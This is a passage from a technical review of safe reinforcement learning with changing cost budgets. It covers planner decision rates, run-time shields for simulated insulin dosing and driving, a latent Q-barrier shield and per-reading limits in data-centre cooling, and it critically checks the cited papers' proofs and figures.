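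Other experiments tighten a limit during a run, but the limit isn't cumulative, so the system doesn't have to make up for costs it has already incurred. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers the maximum estimated cost of a single step when a monitored ratio rises above 1. If the policy's action exceeds the new maximum, the system replaces it with the lowest-risk allowed action or a cautious fallback. The paper describes its guarantee as local and dependent on the quality of the cost estimate. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), two moving objects limit where a cart balancing a pole may go, and the cart reaches its goal without hitting either limit.

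### Two decisions a second

A new budget takes effect only when the system next makes a plan. On an NVIDIA A6000 GPU, Chen and colleagues measured 2.1 decisions a second for SDGD and 1.1 for TREBI. A car at 100 km/h travels about 13 metres between SDGD's decisions and 25 metres between TREBI's. At these rates, both planners are too slow to be the only controller of a car or of a robot that has to catch its balance. A slow planner could still choose a route or a target speed and leave the steering to a faster controller.

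Large ships allow much more time for each decision. The recorded tracks in the Singapore Strait give a position every ten seconds, and SDGD could make 21 decisions in that time. SDGD is also fast enough to bid for a single advertiser if the system updates its bids every 20 seconds, as Kuaishou's does. But Meituan's live test had 29,660 advertisers. Updating all their bids every 20 seconds would take nearly 1,500 decisions a second, or about 700 graphics cards if each card planned for one advertiser at a time. Planning for many advertisers together would require considerably fewer cards.

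Replanning every four steps, as Lin and colleagues tried with TREBI, would let SDGD supply about eight actions a second, but up to four actions could still follow the old budget after it is cut. *Amortizing Trajectory Diffusion with Keyed Drift Fields* (2026) warns more generally that removing noise in many steps causes delays and can make real-time control brittle.

*Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (2025) describes a faster diffusion planner that updates its previous plan with a few denoising steps instead of starting again. It makes decisions 11 to 24.8 times as often as planners that start afresh each time. The same gain would take SDGD to between 23 and 52 decisions a second. After a budget cut, though, the previous plan was made for the old budget, and a few steps may not change it enough. The system would probably need to start a new plan whenever the budget changed,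 which would bring back the half-second delay when a quick response matters most.

Other methods train a fast network to imitate a slow planner. *Accelerating Diffusion Planners in Offline RL via Reward-Aware Consistency Trajectory Distillation* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) produces a plan in one step, up to 142 times faster than comparable diffusion models. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reaches more than 800 decisions a second on a laptop CPU. Both groups tested their methods on tasks that score only reward. *Don’t Trade Off Safety* applies a similar idea to tasks with cost limits by extracting a simple policy from a diffusion model.

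A fast copy of SDGD would have to reproduce its response to every budget a user might set, including a much smaller one introduced mid-episode. If the copy learned only from examples with constant or rising budgets, it would not have been taught how to respond to a cut.

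## Insulin dosing for patients not seen in training

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) kept the budget fixed and changed the environment, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' tests. They trained eight algorithms to recommend insulin and meals to a simulated person with diabetes, then tested them on other simulated people whose bodies respond differently. For seven of the eight, time in the target glucose range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower in the new patients than in the training patient. A *shield*, which checks actions at run time without retraining the policy, recovered part of the loss.

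### The simulated patients

Insulin lowers blood glucose, and food raises it. In the simulator, patients with type 1 diabetes make no insulin of their own, while patients with type 2 make some but respond to it weakly. Every five minutes, the policy receives 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, the insulin still active from earlier doses and the time until the next meal. It then recommends a dose of insulin (a *bolus*) and an amount of food. A pump supplies background insulin at a rate the policy can't change, but one group of type 2 patients has no pump.

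Two patients with identical readings may need different doses because they differ in insulin sensitivity or speed of absorption, which are not among the policy's inputs. The simulator rejects some recommendations, such as a bolus when glucose is already low or a second meal within an hour. Patients may also ignore recommendations, but in the main experiments they accept all those the simulator allows.

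The 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults) come from *Simglucose* (Xie, 2018), a Python version of a simulator that US regulators have approved. The type 2 patients are the same 30 virtual patients with altered parameters, such as a higher weight and a weaker response to insulin. The three diabetes settings are therefore less independent than three groups of real patients would be.

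For each diabetes setting and age group, Kwon and colleagues trained every algorithm on patient 1 alone, in one-day episodes. They used a single patient because data on real patients are scarce. They then tested the policies on patients 2 to 10 for seven days at a time. Eight algorithms, three settings and three age groups make 72 combinations.

### Time in range, the risk index and the cost

Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The review *Time in range* reports that a 2019 international consensus recommends, for most patients, more than 70% of time in range and less than 4% below 70 mg/dL. The second target is needed because time in range does not separate lows from highs, as *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* notes, so a patient with 80% in range could spend the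 other 20% dangerously low.

The *risk index* also takes account of how far glucose strays. Each reading $G$ gets a score of

$$r(G) = 10\,\bigl[1.509\,\bigl((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\bigr)\bigr]^2,$$

and the index is the average score. The score is zero at 112.5 mg/dL and about 7.7 at both ends of the target range. It reaches about 22 at both 50 and 250, although 50 is only 20 below the range and 250 is 70 above it. *Diabetes Technology* explains that the formula corrects for the lopsided glucose scale, which has far more room for high readings than for low ones.

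The algorithms trained on neither measure. Their cost at each step, for a steady glucose level, is

$$c = 0.35\left[\frac{3(70-G)_+}{20} + 10\left(\frac{(54-G)_+}{20}\right)^2 + \frac{(G-180)_+}{50} + 4\left(\frac{(G-250)_+}{50}\right)^2\right],$$

where $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Further terms penalise glucose that is high and rising, or falling quickly. The budget is 100 per one-day episode.

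Kwon and colleagues found that policies with lower costs tended to have a lower risk index, but a policy can meet this budget and still control glucose badly. If glucose stays at 200 all day, the cost is 0.14 at each of the 288 steps. The total of 40 is well within the budget, but time in range is zero and the risk index is 11.6. Kwon and colleagues treat a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as safe, and meeting the budget guarantees neither. For the new patients, they report only clinical measures, which show how much control worsened but not how often a policy exceeded its budget.

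### Results on the new patients

The table gives averages without the shield. RCPO and FOCOPS also penalise cost. CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost, while PCPO and CUP raise reward first and then adjust the policy back towards meeting the constraint.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
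|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The first seven algorithms met both of Kwon and colleagues' safety thresholds on the training patients and missed both on the new ones. PCPO did slightly better on the new patients, but only because it had failed to learn the task.

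The gap between the best and worst of the seven algorithms that worked also shrank, from 6.6 points on the training patients to 3.6 points on the new ones. Some algorithms varied by more than 3.6 points between their own training runs, so a benchmark ranking on the training patients would be little help in choosing an algorithm for new ones.

Some of the drop may occur because patient 1 is easier to treat. In that case, even a policy trained on patient 2 would score lower on patient 2 than the original policy does on patient 1. Training a separate policy on each test patient would show how much of the drop comes from training and testing on different patients. Training on several patients at once might reduce the drop, and would be easy to try in a simulator.

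### Why a safe average says little about the next patient

Suppose a policy has learned to give 3 units of insulin when glucose is 200. In the training patient, each unit lowers glucose by 30, so the level settles at 110. In a new patient, each unit lowers it by 45, so the same dose brings it down to 65, which is too low. The policy received the same readings in both cases, and its training constraint limited expected cost only under the first patient's dynamics.

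Training on more patients helps, but an average can still hide the ones who fare badly. Suppose a policy has a budget of 10 a day and trains on ten patients. Nine have a daily cost of 4 and the tenth has a daily cost of 60, so the mean is 9.6 and the policy passes. A new patient who resembles the tenth will have a cost of six times the budget every day. Because these violations come from a mismatch between the policy and the patient's body, they harm the same person repeatedly instead of being spread among users over time, as chance violations would be.

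One response is to train for the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) requires a policy to satisfy its constraints under every environment in a chosen set. If one unit of insulin might lower glucose by 30 to 80, the largest dose that keeps every patient above 70 is about 1.6 units. At that dose, the original training patient would settle at about 151 instead of 110. Widening the set protects more people but makes treatment less effective for the typical patient, and anyone outside the set has no guarantee.

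Another response is to let the policy keep learning with each new patient. Kwon and colleagues object that this takes many interactions and may violate the constraints while the policy learns, which is unacceptable when mistakes affect a patient's health. They instead leave the policy unchanged and check its actions.

### Forecasting the effect of each dose

The shield's response depends on the current glucose reading:

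1. Below 60 mg/dL, it pushes the policy towards about 15 grams of fast carbohydrate and away from any insulin. This rule uses no forecast.
2. From 60 up to 80, it switches prediction off and mostly leaves the decision to the policy.
3. At 80 or above, it takes the few boluses that the policy considers most likely, pairs each with every possible meal size and forecasts two hours of glucose for each pair.
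4. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold, which is set a little under 180.
5. The policy then chooses using the adjusted probabilities. If no pair failed the check, the forecasts change nothing.

The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70 to allow for forecasting errors. Near that threshold, small amounts of noise made the shield overreact and repeatedly recommend rescue carbohydrates, so Kwon and colleagues switch prediction off between 60 and 80. The check would be of little use in that range anyway, because each forecast starts from the current reading and a patient already at 75 would fail whatever the action.

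The shield relies most on the policy when glucose is approaching a dangerous low, even though the policy may be wrong about this patient. Under fixed rules, the simulator still rejects any bolus when glucose is below 70, and the shield discourages large boluses when it is between 70 and 180.

To forecast glucose for someone new, the shield uses a neural network that has learned several typical patterns of response, $G_1, \dots, G_K$. It predicts the change in glucose as a weighted sum,

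$$\Delta\hat{y} = w_1 G_1 + \dots + w_K G_K,$$

and chooses the weights that best fit the patient's recent readings. This needs a short calculation but no retraining. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tackles a similar problem for Safety-Gymnasium's robots, inferring hidden properties such as mass and friction while the robot operates.

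### How accurate the forecasts need to be

Kwon and colleagues prove that if an action passes the check, glucose stays at 70 or above for the two hours with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof assumes that, also with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than 10 during that time.

This covers one decision at a time. A week contains 84 two-hour periods, so if $\alpha$ were 1% and errors were independent, the chance of at least one failure in a week could be as high as 57%. Errors probably aren't independent, because a forecaster that is wrong about someone's insulin sensitivity will probably be wrong all week.

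It is also unclear whether a margin of 10 mg/dL is enough. On days held out from training, the forecasts were off by 2.8 mg/dL on average. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error was 8 to 20 mg/dL for the type 2 groups and 13 to 30 mg/dL for the type 1 groups, with children the hardest to predict. The average error exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups. Fitting the weights to each patient, instead of using the same weights for everyone with that type of diabetes, reduced the error by 1% to 10%. Kwon and colleagues do not explain why the two tests differ so much.

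### Penalties that do not forbid

An action that fails the check is still possible. The shield multiplies its probability by $e^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is 5, 10 or 15 depending on the algorithm, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The table shows what happens when the policy has one unsafe action and one safe one.

| Policy's chance of choosing the unsafe action | After a penalty of 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
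|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.7% | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
| 99.9% | 87% | 4.3% | 0.03% |

A penalty of 5 works well when the policy spreads its probability across several doses, but it has little effect when one dose has a probability close to 1. That is a concern here because a dose that was always right for the training patient may get such a high probability.

The shield also forecasts outcomes for only the most likely boluses. If all of them fail the check, the penalties shift probability towards unchecked doses. The proof does not cover those doses, or actions that the policy takes despite a penalty.

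### Gains and failures

The table shows how many percentage points of time in range the shield added for the new patients.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
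| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The paper's headline gains of 13–14 percentage points for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO apply only to type 2 patients with a pump, where the shield raised time in range from 79% to 93% for PPO-Lagrangian and from 82% to 95% for CPO. The average gain over all 24 entries in the table is about 5.6 points. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points, but the eight published gains average 4.5. Without the two negative results, the average is almost exactly 6.08.

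Some of the larger gains are also uncertain. RCPO gains 12.7 points, but its shielded score has a standard deviation of more than 10. CRPO's shielded score without a pump has a standard deviation of zero, which three separate training runs would almost never produce, so that result may come from a single run.

With the shield, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian did better on new type 2 patients with a pump than they had on the training patients across all settings. The shield may therefore improve the policies in general, by looking two hours ahead, as well as correct for unfamiliar patients. Testing the shield on the training patients would separate the two effects.

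The shield did the most harm in type 2 patients without a pump. Their glucose became more variable under three of the algorithms, even though time in range rose slightly. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose from 30.9% to 36.4%, just above the 36% limit in *Expert Panel Recommendations for Use of Standardized Glucose Reporting System*. Kwon and colleagues attribute the increase to rescue meals, which raise glucose suddenly, and consider it acceptable in exchange for fewer episodes of low glucose.

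The study also tested a simpler shield modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It withholds insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, gives carbohydrate below 70, and forces a correction dose above 250 if little insulin is active. In type 1 patients, it cut CPO's rate of low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, while the predictive shield cut it only to 5.5%. The simpler shield also produced fewer lows than the predictive one for all eight algorithms in these patients. But it caused rebounds, raising CPO's rate of high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%, and it increased the overall risk index. It might still be the better choice for someone who mainly fears a severe low.

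Forecasting made the tests 33 to 41 times slower than they were with the policy alone. Since the policy acts only once every five minutes, the delay matters less here than it would for a robot.

### When patients do not follow the advice

In another test, simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations. The shield still added 5.0 percentage points of time in range for PPO-Lagrangian and 3.6 for CPO, averaged over all three diabetes settings, and brought both to about 81%. These figures slightly overstate the shield's benefit, because Kwon and colleagues tried four penalty sizes for each algorithm and reported the one with the highest time in range.

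Real patients may follow only part of the advice. The shield checks each bolus together with a meal, so someone who takes the insulin but skips the food gets a combination the shield may have rejected. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals and acute stress could also make the forecasts wrong, and that the system needs testing on real patient data before anyone relies on it.

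## Driving simulations with a shield that rations the budget

The insulin shield checks doses against fixed glucose limits, so it behaves the same way whatever budget the user sets. The Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS) instead divides the remaining budget evenly over the steps left and rejects any driving action that would use more than one step's share (Tomashevskiy, 2026, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*). In simulated traffic, this cut the collision rate by about 92%. The paper's proof has a gap that is easy to close, but the guarantee also requires an action within that share to be available at every step, which is much harder to ensure.

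### One step's share

With $z_t$ for the remaining budget and $H$ for the episode length, the most that an action may cost at step $t$ is

$$\tau_t = g_t \cdot \frac{z_t}{H - t}.$$

The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. If the policy's proposed action has a cost above $\tau_t$, the shield replaces it with a fallback, the available action with the lowest predicted risk. The policy needs no retraining, and a new budget changes only $z_t$.

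Suppose the budget is 10, the episode has 100 steps and traffic is light, so $g_t = 1$. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes no practical difference here.)

| Step | Threshold if the car has spent nothing | Threshold if it has spent 0.1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 10.00 | 0.10 |

The shield blocks an action with a cost of 1 at step 0, but allows it at step 90 if the car has incurred no cost so far. The car can then incur a cost of 1 at each of the last ten steps. Tomashevskiy wants to prevent short bursts of unsafe behaviour, but this rule prevents only the early ones.

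In steady traffic, the formula keeps the shield's threshold level or raises it as the episode goes on, unless the fallback itself costs more than the threshold. This is because an action that costs no more than its share of the budget leaves at least as large a share for every later step. Tomashevskiy describes the opposite pattern, writing that the shield can be more lenient early in an episode and tightens as cost accumulates.

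The rule suits small, continuous costs better than the all-or-nothing costs of Safety Gym. With a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, the first share is 0.025, so the shield would block every unsafe step until step 975. If the robot had used none of the budget by then, it could be unsafe for all of the last 25 steps.

### Closing the gap in the proof

Tomashevskiy's Theorem 2 states that if every action costs at most its threshold, and the thresholds add up to at most the budget, then the total cost stays within the budget. This is true, but the thresholds usually add up to more. For the car that spends nothing, they add up to

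$$10\left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{99} + \dots + \frac{1}{1}\right) \approx 52.$$

So when a car has a budget of 10 and incurs no cost, the theorem's upper bound on its cost is still 52. In light traffic, the thresholds add up to exactly 10 only if the car uses its full share at every step before the last.

A different argument gives the result that Tomashevskiy wants. At least one step is always left and $g_t$ is at most 1, so $\tau_t$ never exceeds $z_t$. No action can therefore use more than the remaining budget, which is the step-by-step condition that Wachi and colleagues derived for keeping a whole episode within its budget. This condition holds in every episode, not just on average.

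This argument doesn't need the division by $H - t$. A shield that allowed any action with a cost of up to $z_t$ would also keep the total within the budget, as long as such an action was always available. Rationing limits how quickly the car uses its budget. By step $t$, the car has used at most a fraction $t/H$ of it, so if a user halved the budget at the midpoint, the car would not already have exceeded the new limit.

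*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) describes a much looser shield for defending computer networks, which blocks costly actions only once the budget has run out. With 0.5 left, it could still allow an action with a cost of 3. The paper therefore measures how often episodes exceed their budgets and does not claim that the shield alone prevents overruns.

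### The need for an affordable fallback

Both versions of the proof assume that there is always an available action whose cost is at or below the threshold. The implemented shield can't ensure this, because its fallback is the least risky action available at that moment, which may still exceed the threshold.

CPSS can fail when the car must choose between two roads. If the journey has two steps and a budget of 10, the first step's share is 5. The valley road has an immediate cost of 2 and the hill road 4, so CPSS accepts either. It checks only the immediate cost, so it misses that leaving the valley would exceed the remaining budget of 8. If the policy proposed a third road with an immediate cost above 5, the fallback would choose the valley.

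Rationing also makes the assumption harder to meet than necessary. Suppose that, in the 100-step example, the car reaches a busy junction at step 10 with its whole budget left, and every action there has a cost of 0.5. The threshold is 0.11, so no action passes, even though the budget would cover twenty such steps. Dense traffic lowers the threshold further through $g_t$, at the same time as it is likely to make low-cost actions scarce.

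The shield also needs each action's cost before the car takes it. In the merging experiments, the cost depends on the distance to the nearest vehicle, and so partly on what other drivers do next. If an action with a predicted cost of 0.1 actually costs 3 because a neighbour swerves, the shield can only deduct the 3 from the budget afterwards. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the cost estimate.

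### Fewer collisions, smaller gaps

Tomashevskiy tested CPSS in four environments from highway-env, a driving simulator. A policy trained with DQN (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of each available action) controlled the car with and without the shield. Each environment had four traffic settings, from stationary to highly changeable, and the table gives collision rates averaged over them.

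| Environment | Without shield | With CPSS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.1119 | 0.0120 | 89.3% |
| Highway | 0.0855 | 0.0051 | 94.1% |
| Intersection | 0.0450 | 0.0073 | 83.8% |
| Racetrack | 0.0863 | 0.0032 | 96.3% |
| Average | 0.0822 | 0.0069 | 91.6% |

The shield helped in every setting, but the policy was more sensitive to changing traffic with the shield than without it. Between the stationary and the most changeable settings, the average rate rose from 0.075 to 0.082 without the shield and from 0.0015 to 0.0100, more than sixfold, with it. In the most changeable merging traffic, the shield reduced collisions by only about 22%.

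Cars with the shield also had a smaller minimum distance to other vehicles or road boundaries in 15 of the 16 combinations of environment and traffic setting. This is odd because the shield penalises proximity, and the paper's measure of proximity risk did fall sharply. Tomashevskiy attributes the smaller distances to the shield intervening selectively rather than forcing cars to keep large gaps. Both results could be true if the cars were rarely close to anything but came very close for a moment.

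Some of the published numbers look unreliable, though. In the three changing settings of the merging task, the collision rates without the shield are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254, while the minimum distances are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41. The tables also give the same standard deviations for both measures. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to share digits in this way, so at least some of the entries are probably copying errors.

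The only baseline is the policy without a shield, so the experiments can't show whether the improvement came from rationing the budget, from the traffic factor, or from having a fallback that avoids nearby cars. A shield with one fixed threshold would have been an obvious comparison.

Other shields had already prevented collisions without a cumulative budget. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a simulated car that learned to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but still crashed at the end of training without one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) used a shield that computes which states a car could reach. Across 2,000 traffic scenarios, this shield reduced collisions from ten to zero, and the car reached its goal slightly more often. These results aren't directly comparable with Tomashevskiy's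 because the simulators and policies differ.

The CPSS results also don't include reward, so they don't show whether the cars still made good progress. Theorem 3 bounds the loss of reward in terms of how often the shield intervenes, but its proof counts a loss only at the steps where the shield intervenes. One intervention can affect the rest of the journey. For example, a car that the shield keeps out of a gap may miss its exit.

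The paper also does not report the budget, the total cost of any episode, or any test with more than one budget. The collision results are therefore evidence that the shield makes driving safer in simulation, but not that it keeps cars within a budget set at run time.

### Too cautious or unsafe

In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) criticise methods that turn a limit on total cost into a limit at each step. They argue that this loses information about the whole episode and can make a policy too cautious or unsafe. They are criticising offline training methods, but CPSS, a run-time shield, can fail in both ways. Early in an episode, it refuses actions that fit within the remaining budget, and it can accept a low-cost action that leads to high costs later.

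In their tests on DSRL, one such training method, CPQ, had both problems. On the driving tasks, its average cost was only 6% of the budget, but its normalised reward was −0.06. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its average cost was 2.79 times the budget.

Gong and colleagues instead sort whole recorded episodes into desirable ones, which stayed within the budget and earned high reward, and undesirable ones, which went over budget or earned little. They then train a policy to make desirable episodes more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The policy's average cost was within the limit on all three DSRL suites, at 0.92, 0.52 and 0.55 times the budget. But the budget determines which episodes count as safe, so changing it requires sorting the data and training again, which CPSS avoids.

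Control engineers face a similar problem when they divide an allowed probability of failure among time steps. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) requires the shares to add up to no more than the total, a condition that CPSS's thresholds usually break. Equal shares are simple but generally conservative, according to *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021). In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), equal shares of a 3% failure limit left the true risk far below it, while an algorithm that moved risk to the steps that needed it brought the true risk very close to the limit.

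CPSS wastes less of the budget than fixed equal shares do because it carries unused budget forward. But it can't use the budget for later steps early, even when the car is about to leave heavy traffic for an empty road.

### Comparing the whole budget with future cost

The latent Q-barrier compares the whole remaining budget with the predicted cost of the rest of the episode, so it doesn't ration the budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds the barrier to SCARED, a policy from *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) designed to adapt to unfamiliar tasks by using the record of its earlier episodes. SCARED receives the remaining budget as an input, but without the barrier, nothing checks its actions against that budget.

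The shield summarises the current state and past episodes in a list of numbers, called a latent state. Four networks use this to predict the future cost of each candidate action, and the shield takes the highest prediction, $\hat{Q}(a)$. It then multiplies the action's weight by

$$e^{-\max(0,\ \hat{Q}(a) - z)}.$$

An action that fits the remaining budget $z$ keeps its full weight. An action that would exceed it gets a penalty that grows with the predicted overspend, whereas the insulin shield penalizes every failing action equally. Suppose 5 units remain and the policy rates three actions equally good.

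| Predicted future cost | Weight | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 73% |
| 6 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.5% |

If its predictions were exact, this shield would favour the hill road, which has a total cost of 9, over the valley road, which has a total cost of 11. It would also allow an action that has a cost of 1 at step 0 of a 100-step episode if the predicted total was at most 10. When a robot has too many possible actions to list, the shield samples eight from the policy and chooses among them.

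But even an action that is certain to exceed the budget can keep a substantial chance of being chosen. The second action in the table would overspend by 1, and the policy still chooses it more than a quarter of the time. The penalty also depends on the units of cost, because the same overspend gets a far larger penalty when it is measured as 1,000 grams than as 1 kilogram.

### What the error bound covers

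Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the cost of an episode. Let $m_0$ be the starting budget minus the lowest predicted cost among the first candidate actions. Then

$$C(\tau) - b \le -m_0 + \sum_t \left(\Delta^{\text{sel}}_t + \Delta^{\text{bell}}_t + L\epsilon\right).$$

The first error term, $\Delta^{\text{sel}}_t$, is the predicted cost of the chosen action minus the lowest predicted cost among the candidates. $\Delta^{\text{bell}}_t$ is the amount by which the predicted cost falls short of the cost just incurred plus the predicted cost afterwards. In $L\epsilon$, $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the error in predicting the next latent state, and $L$ measures how strongly that error affects the predicted cost.

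The earlier gamble, with a one-in-ten chance of a breakdown that costs 50, shows how the bound works. The budget is 10 and the cautious action costs nothing, so $m_0 = 10$. The gamble has an expected cost of 5, so choosing it makes $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ equal to 5. If the breakdown happens, the actual cost is 45 more than predicted, so $\Delta^{\text{bell}}$ is 45. With no other errors, the bound is $-10 + 5 + 45 = 40$, which equals the overspend. Nobody could have calculated this bound before the episode, because $\Delta^{\text{bell}}$ depends on whether the breakdown happens.

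Small errors also add up over an episode. In the benchmark's running tasks, episodes last 200 steps and budgets go up to 5. An average error of 0.05 per step would add 10 to the bound, twice the largest budget.

The tested software is more lenient than the shield in the theorem. Before checking an action, it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task. With 10 units left and a factor of 1.5, an action with a predicted cost of 14 gets no penalty. Kwon and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't certify the safety of the whole system.

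### Results on five benchmarks

In DarkRoom, an agent searches a grid for a hidden goal while avoiding hidden obstacles. Point and Car are similar tasks for simulated robots that can't sense goals or hazards from a distance. In all three, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in testing. Ant and HalfCheetah are running robots that must discover a speed limit. The table compares the Q-barrier's results with those of SCARED alone, averaged over a range of budgets.

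| Task | Change in reward | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |

Reward rose on four tasks and cost fell on all five, though only slightly on Point and Car. Kwon and colleagues also report cost reductions of 25.3% and 19.7% on those two tasks, but these figures exclude the first one or two episodes, when the shield increased the cost.

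They also tested the parts of the system separately, which Tomashevskiy did not. On DarkRoom, a version with the same extra training but no shield had an average cost of 2.00, compared with 0.92 for the full system. In another test, they replaced the budget check with a penalty on all predicted cost. At the standard penalty strength, the budget check gave 21% more reward than the penalty, at a slightly lower cost. This is good evidence that using the remaining budget helps, at least on DarkRoom.

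Average cost stayed within most of the budgets tested, but exceeded some that were close to zero. Kwon and colleagues explain that even a small prediction error can be larger than such a budget. The soft penalty probably contributes too. When no budget remains, an action with a predicted cost of 0.5 still keeps 61% of its weight (before any rescaling of costs). Kwon and colleagues also tried a stricter shield that removes such actions completely, but the results were similar on most tasks. On HalfCheetah, the strict shield had a higher cost than the soft one, possibly because small prediction errors changed which actions it removed.

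CPSS assumes that the shield can find an action within the remaining budget, and the experiments also measure how often it could. When some budget was left, at least one of the eight candidate actions passed the check in more than 99% of decisions on Point and Car, 97% on Ant, and 79% on HalfCheetah. Doubling the number of candidates on HalfCheetah made almost no difference. HalfCheetah also had the largest errors in predicting the next latent state, so the shield may have rejected actions that were within budget.

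Predictions can also get worse during use. Kwon and colleagues trained the Point and Car policies on histories of about 20 episodes, then ran them for 100 episodes without retraining. On Point, the average cost rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100, above 10, the smallest budget in the main tests. On Car, the reward fell almost to zero.

The adjustable penalty in Kwon and colleagues' algorithm-distillation method might catch this kind of decline, because it responds to actual costs. But the penalty starts at zero in every new deployment, so it can't protect the first episode. It also uses only the predicted cost of the next step, so it would favour the valley road.

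## Data-centre cooling: limits on every reading, with no episodes

CPSS spreads a total budget over an episode of known length, but a cooling plant usually has neither a total budget nor episodes. Its operators set a limit for each temperature, pressure or flow reading, and the limit applies at all times because the plant never resets.

Two groups have published detailed trials of learned controllers in working plants. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested one at two chiller plants, which supply cold water to large buildings. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested another in two server rooms of a Chinese data centre. Both controllers saved energy and kept to their limits about as well as the conventional controllers they replaced,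 although conventional controls still handled part of the safety.

### Nothing to save up or overspend

Let $x_t$ be a reading at step $t$ and $u_t$ the limit in force at that moment. The requirement is

$$x_t \le u_t \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

The limit applies to each temperature reading separately, so the controller has no cumulative budget to track. If the limit is 25°C, a week at 21°C does not make an hour at 27°C acceptable, and an hour at 27°C does not have to be offset by cooler readings later.

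The standard model can express a limit on every reading by counting each reading over its limit as one violation and setting the budget to zero. Many limits are then no harder to handle than one, because the system can add up all the violations and require the total to be zero, which is a single budget. McMahan and Zhu's proof that two budgets can make it hard to find even a safe policy doesn't apply here, since it requires budgets above zero.

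Good results on one reading can't make up for bad results on another. In a case study of an Australian university's chillers, *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) claims that its learned controller adhered to constraints better overall than a rule-based one. But it broke the chillers' minimum-load limit more often, though only briefly and when demand was low.

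The controller still has to look ahead. In Luo and colleagues' plants, a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off may be safe for the next reading but make a violation unavoidable an hour later.

Cooling plants can have cumulative limits too. The chillers in Luo and colleagues' study had to share the running time in set proportions over several weeks. The learned controller did not choose the order in which chillers started and stopped, because that would have meant predicting weeks ahead.

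### A new limit and the heat already stored

A changed limit applies from the next reading, but the room may need time to reach it. Suppose the air entering the servers is at 24°C, full cooling would eventually bring it to 18°C, and each five-minute step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After $n$ steps of full cooling, the temperature is

$$18 + 6 \times 0.9^n.$$

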